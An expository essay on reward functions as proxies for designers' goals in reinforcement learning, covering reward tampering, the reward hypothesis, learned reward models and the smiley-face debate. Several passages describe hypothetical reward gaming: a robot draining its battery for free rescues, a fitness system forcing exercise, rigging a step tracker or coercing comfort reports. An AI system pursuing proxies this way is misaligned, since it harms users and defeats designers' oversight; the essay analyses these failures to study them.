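# Reward as a stand-in for the designer's goal in reinforcement learning

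## What is reward, and whose goal does it express?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, that grades the results. In supervised learning, the more familiar kind, a person supplies examples with the right answers. A reinforcement learner is never given the right answers, so it has to find out by trial which actions raise its reward. Engineers have trained programs this way to play Go, race simulated cars and choose the news story at the top of a web page.

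Barto and Sutton, in the *Preface to the Second Edition* of their standard textbook, credit much of the early impulse behind reinforcement learning to A. Harry Klopf, a scientist with the US Air Force. Klopf held that systems that try to maximise something differ in kind from systems that only seek an equilibrium, as a thermostat does. The theory doesn't specify what to maximise. Singh, Lewis and Barto point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) that the mathematics and the algorithms work the same way whatever the source of the rewards, as long as the rewards are bounded. But the people who build a system want a particular result, such as a tidy office, a car that arrives safely, or users who are happy with what they read. Since the learning algorithm works only on the reward, which is a number, that number has to stand in for the result they want.

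### The loop

The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the usual model. At each time step $t$, the learner (also called the agent) receives a description of its situation, the state $S_t$, and picks an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, always a single number, and a new state $S_{t+1}$. Everything outside the learner is its environment. In many real tasks the learner gets only an observation, a partial view of the state such as a camera image, but the loop is the same.

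One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its learning component makes only the high-level decisions, based only on whether the battery is high or low. The robot can search for cans or stand still and wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also return to base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of +1. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, which receives a reward of −3 and starts again fully charged.

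A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions in each state. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a policy, and so is "always search". Comparing the two takes some measure of success over the long run. The usual measure is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

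The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward counts, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost in full. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. For example, a reward of +1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following that policy. A value function gives the value of every state. A learner has only estimates of these values, which it uses to choose its actions. Because the return from now equals the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step, the value of each state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. This gives an equation for each state, and in a small problem one can solve the equations directly.

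The chapter leaves the robot's numbers open, so suppose the following. A spell of searching brings in two cans on average, and a spell of waiting one. A search on a high battery runs it down to low half the time. A search on a low battery kills it half the time, and yields no cans when it does. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the cautious policy, which recharges when low, gives

$$v(\text{high}) = 2 + 0.9\left[\tfrac{1}{2}v(\text{high}) + \tfrac{1}{2}v(\text{low})\right], \qquad v(\text{low}) = 0 + 0.9\,v(\text{high})$$

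and these work out at about 13.8 for a high battery and 12.4 for a low one. Always searching gives 8.75 and 6.25. The cautious policy is in fact the best there is for these numbers. A stop at the base earns nothing in itself, yet it pays, because of what comes after it.

A real learner does not know the probabilities and has to work from experience. One common method, and the one Singh and colleagues used in their experiments, is Q-learning. The learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After every step it moves that estimate a little way, set by the learning rate $\alpha$, towards what has just happened:

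$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\right]$$

Suppose the robot's estimate for searching on a low battery is 10. It searches, the battery dies, and the reward is −3. The robot is rescued and now has a high battery, where its highest estimate is 13. The bracket comes to −3 + 0.9 × 13 = 8.7, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate drops from 10 to 9.87. After enough updates like this, the estimate for recharging is higher than the one for searching, and the policy changes.

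The formula takes in only the reward $r$ and the new state $s'$ from what happened in the office during that step, and only $r$ indicates whether what happened was good or bad. The formula has no term for the tidiness of the room or for the person who had to get up and fetch the robot. If those things matter, $r$ has to reflect them.

### Where the number comes from

The can-collecting robot gets its +1 from the reward module, the machinery that detects a soda can and issues the number. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this machinery the reward process and list its usual parts. The reward function is the rule that turns inputs into a number, and is typically a program running on a nearby computer. The process also needs a way to collect the sensory data that the rule uses, and it often includes a channel through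 which a user can update the rule. For the can-collecting robot, the module might be a switch in the bin, a battery gauge and a few lines of code.

*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) traces the reward in several well-known systems and finds that it came from people each time. In Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced upright, the programmers decided that balancing the pole for longer was better and coded that into the simulation. Even in Go, where the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment, human rule sets disagree in rare cases about who has won, so the developers of the Go program AlphaGo had to adopt one that a computer can score. Newer methods instead learn the reward rule from human judgements, and the learned rule is called a reward model.

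In the textbook's diagram, the learner receives its reward from the environment, along with the state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* draws the boundary by control more than by physical location, so anything the learner cannot change at will counts as part of the environment. By that test, a robot's motors and sensors are part of the environment, as are an animal's muscles. The learner may know exactly how its rewards are computed and still find the task hard, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. But the computation defines the task, so the learner must not be able to change it.

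Singh and colleagues think the usual diagram is "seriously misleading" when applied to animals, because it suggests that reward is an object in the world, like food. Their version divides the environment in two. The external environment is the world beyond the body, and the internal environment consists of systems inside the organism but outside the part that learns. The internal environment contains the "critic", their name for whatever produces the reward. In an animal, the dopamine system does this. The animal senses food, and its brain turns the sensory signals into reward. On this view all rewards are internal, and a robot that carries its own reward code has the same structure.

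The two pictures, both of which Barto helped develop, conflict less than they seem to. Both place the critic outside the learner. They differ in where they put the organism's skin, which the textbook never treated as the boundary between learner and environment. Later in the textbook, Barto and Sutton compare reward to a signal inside an animal's brain rather than to an object or event in its surroundings. The choice between the pictures still matters. Mathewson notes that a reward fixed in the environment lets researchers compare different learners against a single standard, which they lose once each learner has its own reward. But researchers who place the reward inside the learner can build an environment without designing a reward for it.

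The split picture also makes it easier to see how much depends on the textbook's criterion. The model assumes that the learner cannot alter the reward computation, which is trivially true in a simulated maze. But a program that computes reward on a nearby computer is part of the physical world the learner acts on, and Everitt and colleagues built their analysis around learners capable enough to interfere with it.

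In an animal, the module expresses nobody's goal, because evolution shaped it. Singh and colleagues therefore keep the fitness function, which measures how well a creature does over its lifetime, separate from the reward function that drives its learning. An engineered system, however, has a designer who wrote the reward function to achieve a goal.

### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis is the conjecture that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total, over time, of a single number that the agent receives. Confidence that reward can stand in for the designer's goal rests on this conjecture, which Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates to a 2004 statement by Sutton.

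Not all researchers consider the reward hypothesis settled. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the dogmas that have shaped their field. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, aim to specify the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than argue for or against it.

According to the reward hypothesis, for any goal there is some reward whose maximisation amounts to pursuing that goal. Even if this is always true, it doesn't show that the reward function a particular programmer wrote is the right one. The word "goal" also has two uses here. In the textbook, the agent's goal is by definition to maximise reward, while the designers have goals of their own and must set up the rewards so that an agent that maximises them also achieves the designers' goals.

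### Alice, Bob and four different things

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate these two senses with a thought experiment. Alice is a designer with a task in mind, and Bob is a learner that maximises whatever reward it is given. Alice faces two questions: what is the task, and what signal will convey it to Bob? Abel and colleagues suggest that reward is best seen as an answer to the second question. The task itself belongs to Alice, who may know far more about it than Bob could ever perceive or represent.

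They have a simple illustration of how much a task can contain. Picture a small grid with a goal square and a fire square. One would normally describe the task as reaching the goal as quickly as possible. That description is silent on which failure is worse, walking straight into the fire or standing at the start for ever, and Alice surely has a view. So Abel and colleagues let her state her task in richer ways, for example as a set of acceptable policies or as a ranking that puts some policies above others. (They also prove that some tasks of these kinds are beyond any reward function of the standard sort.)

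*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes the same distinction in mathematical notation. A true reward function $r^*$, which the agent does not know, expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes. The agent instead optimises a proxy $\hat{r}$ that approximates $r^*$. This notation is convenient, but it requires that the designer's preferences can be expressed as a number for every outcome. Alice's preferences need not meet this requirement, because she can rank a few policies and have no opinion about the rest.

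Four things are easy to confuse: Alice's goal, the reward function she writes, the number the learner actually receives, and whatever the trained system ends up pursuing. The example of the can-collecting robot is enough to show how each can differ from the one before it.

Suppose Alice, the designer, wants an office free of cans and also wants nobody to have to go looking for a stranded robot. The reward function, with +1 for a can and −3 for a rescue, is her attempt to write that goal down. If she forgets the penalty, a rescue earns 0. With the other numbers unchanged, always searching is then worth 15.5 on a high battery and 14.5 on a low one, against 13.8 and 12.4 for the cautious policy. Since a rescue now recharges the robot without a penalty, the best policy is to run the battery flat again and again and let the staff carry the robot home. Always searching remains the best policy unless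 the penalty is at least about three-quarters of the reward for a can. The learner is working properly and does very well by the function it was given, but that function leaves out half of what Alice wanted.

Suppose the penalty is restored, but the switch in the bin also trips whenever the lid slams. The rule in the code is still +1 for a can, and Alice would still endorse it, but the learner also receives +1 for slamming the lid. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task, from the observed reward, which the reward process sends to the learner. The learner learns only from the observed reward. Checking the code would not reveal the fault, because the code is correct.

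What a trained system pursues is a separate question, and Bob's example can't answer it because Bob maximises reward by stipulation, as does the learner in much of the theory. Barto and Sutton call maximising total reward the agent's sole objective, and Everitt and colleagues apply the term "RL agent" to any agent that optimises a reward signal, but these are definitions. Training produces a policy, and quite different policies can earn the same reward. If every can in the training office stood on a desk, a robot that heads for cans and a robot that heads for desks and grabs whatever is there would have identical records. They would behave differently in an office with cans on the floor. Hubinger and co-authors distinguish outer alignment, which concerns the process that trains a model, from inner alignment, which concerns what the learned model itself optimises, if it optimises anything.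 Everitt and colleagues adopt these terms but analyse only outer alignment.

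## Why do programmers use a proxy instead of the goal itself?

Alice's robot went wrong because she rewarded it for cans when she wanted a tidy office and staff who could get on with their work. Designers can sometimes reward the goal itself, as in chess. A player has won when the enemy king is under attack and has no legal way out, and a short program can check for that after every move. A reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw fully captures the goal of a designer who wants a winning program.

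Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that games suit research because they come with a score or a clear winner. Ordering food, answering emails and running a business come with neither. The objective of such a task is available only through the intentions of the person who wants it done, so the designer has to substitute a measurable proxy.

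### Four obstacles

One reason programmers use a proxy is that sensors may be unable to measure the goal itself. A reward module works on inputs from sources such as cameras, keyboards and databases. These can record a smile, a typed answer or a cancelled subscription, but not how content a person feels. Peace is hard to measure because it consists of an enormous number of facts about what people in different places are doing and what they fear. Many of those facts concern events that don't happen, such as a war that diplomats prevented, and these leave little for a sensor to detect.

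Even with a meter for feelings, a programmer would still have to write the rule that turns its readings into a reward, and nobody knows how to write it. The programmer would have to decide whether happiness means pleasure at this moment or satisfaction with one's life on reflection, and how much joy in one person makes up for misery in another. Leike and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to users understanding their own objectives only implicitly. People can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but could not list the pixels that make the difference, and "a helpful answer" is a similar concept. The difficulty extends to small household matters. Abel and colleagues quote a remark by Littman and co-authors that it is hard to put a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

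Engineers have sometimes written a formula even for goals that are hard to define, such as good translation. BLEU, a common automatic score for machine translation, measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human reference translation. Leike and colleagues class it among the poor proxies that produce degenerate results when a system optimises them directly.

Even a clear goal can be hard to learn from if the outcome comes late. In chess the reward arrives only at the end, and the learner must work out which of its forty or so moves deserve the credit, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Chess programs manage by playing millions of games against themselves. A learner whose goal is peace has only one world to try it in, and it may take ten years to find out whether a treaty worked. With one step a day and a discount rate of 0.99, the return multiplies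 a reward ten years off by about $10^{-16}$, so the reward has practically no effect on what the learner does today. A designer can push the discount rate closer to 1, but the learner must then divide the credit among some 3,650 days of actions based on a single outcome. Designers often add rewards for progress along the way, which deliberately makes the reward differ from the goal.

The remaining obstacle is the time human judgement takes. In principle, someone could watch the learner and type in a reward after each action, without a special sensor or formula. But learners need far more rewards than a person can usually supply. In 2018 Leike and colleagues noted that a system could take weeks of real-time play to learn a single Atari video game, and that feedback on every interaction was usually impractical. Later systems have needed far more. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from Google's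 laboratory DeepMind, generated about a hundred million formal proofs while learning, according to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). At a minute per proof, a human judge working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 800 years to mark them all. AlphaProof could do without a human judge because formal mathematics, like chess, has an exact test of success that a computer can run.

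### From happiness and peace to a number

All four obstacles apply when the goal is world peace or the happiness of a program's users. Suppose Alice now runs an assistant program and wants its users to be happy, meaning that their lives feel good to them. She can't measure that, so the program asks users for a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5 at the end of each conversation.

A rating covers one conversation at one moment. It leaves out whether the advice still looked good a week later and how the rest of the person's life is going. It also depends on what the person takes a 4 to mean, how polite they are, and whether they answer at all. Differences in who answers can change the average a lot. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are content and 400 are miserable. Half of the content users answer, all with a 5, and a tenth of the miserable users answer, all with a 1. The average of those 340 ratings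 is about 4.5. If every content user had given a 5 and every miserable user a 1, it would have been 3.4. If the 40 miserable users who answered stop doing so, the average rises to 5 even though no one is happier.

The rating then has to reach the learning algorithm. A server writes it into a database, and the reward module reads the stored number. The server stores a 5 as a 5, but without any record of where it came from. A delighted user may have chosen it, a toddler may have hit the screen, or a faulty script may have filled in a blank. The reward module receives only the number, so it treats all three cases the same.

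As a proxy for world peace, Alice might use the number of deaths in armed conflict that observers record each year. Deaths are a sensible thing to count because they are among the worst things about war. But the count could be zero in a country under a brutal occupation that nobody dares resist, between two armies ready to fire across a border, or between neighbours who have settled their quarrel for good. The recorded number also differs from the actual number of deaths. Observers have to find out about each death and decide whether it counts, which may be unclear for a gang killing or a child who starves in a besieged town. They may also be unable to reach the places where the fighting is worst.

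Analysts then enter a figure in a file, and a reward module might subtract one point for every thousand deaths. An estimate of 30,000 to 55,000 deaths becomes a single entry of 40,000, and the reward is −40. The entry doesn't record how uncertain the estimate was, who died, or where. A region with no reports adds zero, just as a region with no deaths does. If the last observers leave an area that accounts for 10,000 of those deaths, next year's reward rises from −40 to −30 even though just as many people are being killed.

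Both proxies are reasonable. In ordinary circumstances, a year with fewer recorded deaths is probably more peaceful, and users who rate the program 5 are probably happier with it than users who rate it 1. Designers rely on this correlation between the proxy and the goal, but it may not hold once a learner starts optimizing the proxy. It can fail badly when the proxy is user approval.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

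Many people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score one answer out of five. Engineers can fit a reward model to these comparisons. This eases two of the obstacles, because nobody has to write the concept down as a formula, and a limited number of judgements can support a great deal of training.

The model is usually a neural network that takes in a question $x$ and an answer $y$ and puts out a score $r(x,y)$. Fitting it requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a statistics paper of 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

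$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,A)-r(x,B)]}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 0.73, and if A leads by 3 points, it is 0.95.

Training adjusts the network so that the choices people made become more probable. (Formally, it minimises the sum of $-\log P$ over all comparisons, where $P$ is the probability the network gave to the person's choice.) Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1, but the person picks B. The network had given that choice a probability of 0.27, so training pushes B's score up and A's down in proportion to the error, 0.73. If the person had picked A, training would have pushed the scores the other way and more weakly, in proportion to 0.27. After many comparisons, the network can score answers that no person has seen, and a reinforcement learning algorithm can train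 the assistant on those scores as often as it needs to.

The scores are a poor measure of happiness. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 0 does not mean "neutral". The differences don't measure how much better an answer is, either. If four people in five prefer A to B, the best-fitting difference is $\ln 4$, about 1.4, even if the four found A only very slightly better and the fifth found it disastrous. The judge may also be a hired reader whom the advice doesn't affect.

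Leike and colleagues describe the method as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. People judge outcomes, and the learner works out which actions led to them. The method assumes that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If the second assumption is true, people can train systems to do what they cannot do themselves. Leike and colleagues admit that yes-or-no questions are an exception, since judging the answer "yes" can be as hard as finding it, but they expect the assumption to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation. That seems optimistic, because someone who could not have found the answer may also fail to notice that a plausible explanation is wrong.

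In this set-up the learner still maximises the model's score. A learner that treats people's feedback as evidence about the goal is a different design.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Leike and colleagues give a short proof that a right reward function always exists, assuming there is at least one history in which the agent behaves as the user wants. They take the set of all such histories and reward the agent, every few steps, if and only if its history so far belongs to the set. An agent that maximises this reward behaves as the user wants. The proof is sound but of little practical help, because writing out the set is the original problem. It also needs a reward that depends on the whole history, whereas standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

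Under that restriction, the guarantee no longer holds. Abel and colleagues proved that no such reward exists for some of Alice's sets and rankings of policies, or for some rankings of trajectories, which are particular courses of events.

One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, which makes four policies, and Alice accepts three of them. Suppose the can-collecting robot visits two rooms in turn and works either quietly or noisily in each. Alice doesn't mind noise in one room, but noise in both is too much. She wants the three acceptable policies to be equally good, so quiet–quiet must earn the same reward as both quiet–noisy and noisy–quiet. That means noise in either room can't change the reward. But then noisy–noisy earns as much as the others, so the one policy Alice rejects is also optimal.

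Alice can work around this by giving up the tie. A small penalty for noise in each room ranks noisy–noisy last, but it also ranks quiet–quiet above two policies she likes just as well. For some tasks, even a compromise like this is impossible. Suppose she wants the robot to be consistent, either quiet in both rooms or noisy in both, so that the staff know what to expect. Together, the two consistent policies include one quiet and one noisy visit to each room, and so do the two inconsistent ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total return, so no choice of rewards can rank both consistent policies above both inconsistent ones.

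Both tasks become easy if the state includes a record of what the robot did in the first room. Abel and colleagues stay with Markov rewards partly because rewards over whole histories are hard to learn, as the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length. They also give efficient algorithms that determine whether a suitable Markov reward exists for a given task and environment, and construct one if it does. This makes the limit easier to deal with than the other obstacles, at least in small problems. The limit concerns tasks that Alice can state exactly, in a world whose workings she knows, and goals like happiness or peace meet neither condition.

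### Machines rewarded for smiles

The idea of teaching a machine to recognise the goal and then rewarding it for what it recognises predates today's reward models. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed it for machines far more intelligent than people. He distrusted fixed laws like those in Isaac Asimov's fiction, because laws are ambiguous and a super-intelligent machine might look for loopholes in them. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy.

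Hibbard saw some of the danger and warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, since that might reward behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. Alice's average rating has the same flaw, because it rises when the critics stop rating. Hibbard preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children.

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used the proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a machine with this reward and enough power would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces. Hibbard (2006) replied in a mailing-list post, *Re: Two draft papers*, that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smiley-faces.

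Yudkowsky (2006), in a reply under the same heading, thought that talk of being fooled missed the point. "The AI *is* the code," so it does not inspect its code and reject it for doing the wrong thing. While the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smiley-faces, so trainers never get the chance to label one a mistake. Once it can make them, a vast number of tiny smiles outweighs the trainers' frowns.

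*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a statistical problem with teaching a goal by example. Suppose trainers mark smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats and boats as negative ones. A rule that counts only human smiles fits every example, but so does a rule that also counts molecular smiley-faces, so the outcome depends on how the machine generalises. There are $2^{65536}$ possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and therefore $2^{2^{65536}}$ possible rules for sorting them into smiles and everything else. Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story, possibly a legend, about a network meant to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. It did well on the researchers' own photographs but no better than chance on the Pentagon's, because it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

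Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that this confused reinforcement learning, a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one particular kind of neural network. The objection is partly fair, but any recogniser that learns from examples has to generalise beyond them. Hibbard was right that recognisers would get better, and a present-day vision model can easily tell a smiling person from a smiley-face. But good results on ordinary pictures aren't enough, because a machine that maximises the score will search for whatever scores highest, ordinary or not. Even Leike and colleagues, who have high hopes for learned rewards, concede that machine learning models are vulnerable to inputs altered to mislead them and do poorly on inputs unlike their training data. Even a flawless smile detector would detect smiling rather than happiness, so a machine could score well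 by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles, as in Yudkowsky's example.

Hibbard had changed the design by the time of the exchange. In a 2004 version, which he quotes in his reply, one set of learning processes keeps updating how it recognises human happiness, with people's agreement as its reward. Another set learns how to behave, and its reward is happiness as recognised by the first set. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, and later argued that the machine could mass-produce the agreement too.

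Hibbard (2012) did give up the idea in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, but for a different reason. He now thought that a machine that valued people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He called the smiley-face argument moot. His own objection is arguably stronger, because it applies even to a machine that recognises satisfaction perfectly.

### Rewards built from measurements

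David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook, have a different complaint about human judges. When language models are trained, a person usually marks an answer before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. They argue that this limits what a system can achieve, because the system cannot discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which are signals that arise in the environment as a consequence of the action. For example, a person can supply a grounded reward by eating a cake and reporting whether it was tasty, but not by marking the recipe. Many other signals could be used, including exam results, carbon dioxide levels, error rates and profits.

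No single signal covers everything a user might want, so Silver and Sutton suggest letting a neural network select and combine signals to suit the user's goal. If a user asks the system to "improve my fitness", the reward might be some function of heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken, while for a user who wants to learn Spanish, it might be exam results. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would use those reports to adjust the mixture. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals below it, so that a small amount of human data can guide a large amount of learning. Hibbard's 2004 arrangement was similar in that people's agreement also shaped the reward.

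Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on this type of learner, thinks the plan would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) describes what a powerful enough system could do to increase the fitness reward. It could force the user to do cardio forever on pain of death, or drug them to lengthen their sleep. If "steps taken" means steps on a wearable tracker, it could take the tracker and fix it to a paint shaker. The forced exercise produces real steps, but steps were only a stand-in for what the user wanted. With the paint shaker, the system exploits a second gap, between actual steps and the tracker's record of them.

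Silver had already given a partial answer on a DeepMind podcast, where the interviewer, Hannah Fry, remarked that a system told to minimise her resting heart rate might well take it to zero. In the passage that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that people can give feedback that they are starting to feel uncomfortable, and that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice the distress and switch to a different combination of signals. He applied the same reasoning to a thought experiment about a machine that paves over the world with paperclips, saying it would change course once the paperclips began to upset people. Silver did not claim to have the whole solution, and said that an enormous amount of research remained. Silver and Sutton offer no guarantee of perfect alignment. They compare the process to the way people set each other goals and revise them when they see someone gaming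 the system.

Byrnes objects that a report of discomfort is just another signal. If it counts towards the reward, the system can score higher by forcing people to report that they are comfortable, or by altering them until they do, which is close to the error Hibbard admitted in 2012. To test the adjustable mixture, Byrnes imagines a reward function with a hundred coefficients, one for each measured signal. If every setting leads to dangerous behaviour, a sophisticated method of choosing between them doesn't help. Rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, might remove the motive for drastic plans, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton hope to gain.

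Much depends on that "if". Byrnes gives examples and challenges readers to write down a reward function he can't break, but he doesn't prove that all of them are dangerous. His worst cases also assume a system able to overpower or outwit its user. He agrees that correction works for weaker systems, where engineers train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. If a fitness program sends an exhausted user out for another ten kilometres, the user will complain and the program can adjust. Silver and Sutton's scheme largely automates that loop. The main disagreement is about a system that can foresee the complaint and plan around it. Byrnes has the stronger argument there, because the scheme depends on users remaining free to complain.

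## Can a reward that differs from the goal serve the goal better?

Alice uses ratings because she can't measure happiness, but a designer may choose a reward that differs from her goal even when she could reward the goal exactly. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the example of a chess program, which may learn faster if the designer also rewards it for capturing the opponent's queen instead of only at the end of the game. She doesn't value the capture itself, but rewarding it may help the program win more games.

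### The optimal reward problem

Sorg distinguishes two rewards that people usually treat as one. The designer's reward scores what happens by her standards, and she uses it to judge the system. The internal reward is the number that drives the learning algorithm. The two can depend on different information because, as Bowling and colleagues point out, the designer may observe more than the learner.

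The optimal reward problem is to choose the internal reward whose pursuit by this particular learner yields the most of what the designer wants:

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(h) \;\big|\; \text{this learner pursues } R \text{ in this environment}\,\big]$$

A history $h$ is everything the learner observes and does over its lifetime, $U(h)$ is the designer's total reward for that history, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of internal rewards she is willing to consider. An internal reward $R \in \mathcal{R}$ affects $U(h)$ only through the behaviour it produces, so the best choice can be a reward function that looks nothing like the goal.

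If the designer's own reward is in the set, the best member of the set by definition cannot do worse, but finding that member takes a lot of training. The simplest way is to train the learner on each candidate, add up the designer's reward each time, and keep the candidate with the highest total. This works only if the designer can score the results, at least in tests. Alice could do it for cans in a simulated office, but for her users' happiness she would face the same obstacles as before and would end up tuning one proxy against another.

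### Worms at the end of a corridor

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that an internal reward separate from the designer's helps when the learner is bounded, meaning limited in what it can see, remember or compute. In one of their tests, a simulated bird lives in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. One corridor has a worm at its end, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten.

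The bird knows where it is and whether it is hungry, but it can see a worm only when they are on the same square. It builds a model of its world by counting what has followed each action in each situation, and it can use this model to plan any number of steps ahead. But the model treats the bird's current observation as the complete state of the world, so it doesn't record which corridors the bird has already checked.

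The internal rewards in this test had two parts, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty part is $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. It is 0 when the bird repeats an action immediately, 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred. The best weights that Sorg and colleagues found were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty. They then ran each kind of learner for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials.

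| Learner | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | about 1,200 |
| Bounded, with the tuned internal reward | 0.0745 | about 14,900 |
| Unbounded | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

When its reward was the designer's goal, the bird ate about 1/700 as many worms as a bird that moved at random. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) attributes the failure to the bird's model, which "hallucinates" food in places where the bird has found it before. Suppose the bird steps onto the end of the top corridor and finds a worm. Its counts now show that this step leads to a worm every time. After the bird eats, the next worm is in another corridor, but the model can't represent this, so the bird steps away and comes back. Each failure lowers the estimated chance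 of a worm, to a half, then a third, but never to zero. The model contains no food anywhere else, so no other plan looks better.

The novelty reward breaks this loop because repeated actions get almost no reward, while neglected ones get more. The bird's model is as wrong as before, but the bird now tours the corridors systematically and never stops, because each corridor becomes novel again after the bird has been away for a while. The small weight on eating is still necessary, because without it the bird would have no reason to eat the worms it finds.

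The unbounded learner in the last row remembers the places it has checked since its last meal and uses them when it plans. With the tuned reward, the bounded bird reached about 65% of that learner's score, even though its memory was no better than before.

An agent with a different limitation needs a different reward. In another test, the middle of the grid was a dark room of two squares that the bird's sensor couldn't tell apart. When rewarded only for eating, the bird kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. Sorg and colleagues added a penalty for being where the model had been making errors, and a small bonus for actions the bird had rarely tried. The bird then took the longer route around the room, and its score rose from 0.0138 to 0.0895. The highest possible score without entering the room was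 about 0.0903.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the benefit vanishes for an unbounded learner, because such a learner would already get as much of the designer's reward as possible. In one test, they let the bird see the worm from anywhere but limited how many steps ahead it could plan, in a grid where it never needed to look more than eight steps ahead. With no planning, the bird moved at random whatever its reward, and with eight steps or more, no internal reward beat the designer's own. The tuned reward helped greatly in between, and at some depths it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning. The reasoning behind the conjecture is sound, though one small grid can't establish it in general, and no practical learner gets the most reward possible on a hard task.

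### How much to reward a drink

In 2009, Singh and colleagues posed an earlier, biological version of the problem, with evolution in place of the designer and a fitness score in place of her reward. One of their experiments shows how carefully a designer has to set the reward for something that is useful only as a means to an end.

Singh and colleagues simulated an animal in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating satisfies the animal's hunger for one step, and it can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of steps the animal spends not hungry, so water doesn't contribute to it directly. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They trained Q-learners on each function for lifetimes of 75,000 steps, with food and water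 in different corners from one lifetime to the next.

The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for being fed but thirsty, and 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. The animal is hungry most of the time, so the first two numbers matter most, and the difference between them is a thirst penalty of 0.04. Every function that beat the best food-only function penalized thirst, and fitness was highest when the penalty was 0.04. Under some functions the animal was thirsty far less often, but it spent so long drinking that it ate too little.

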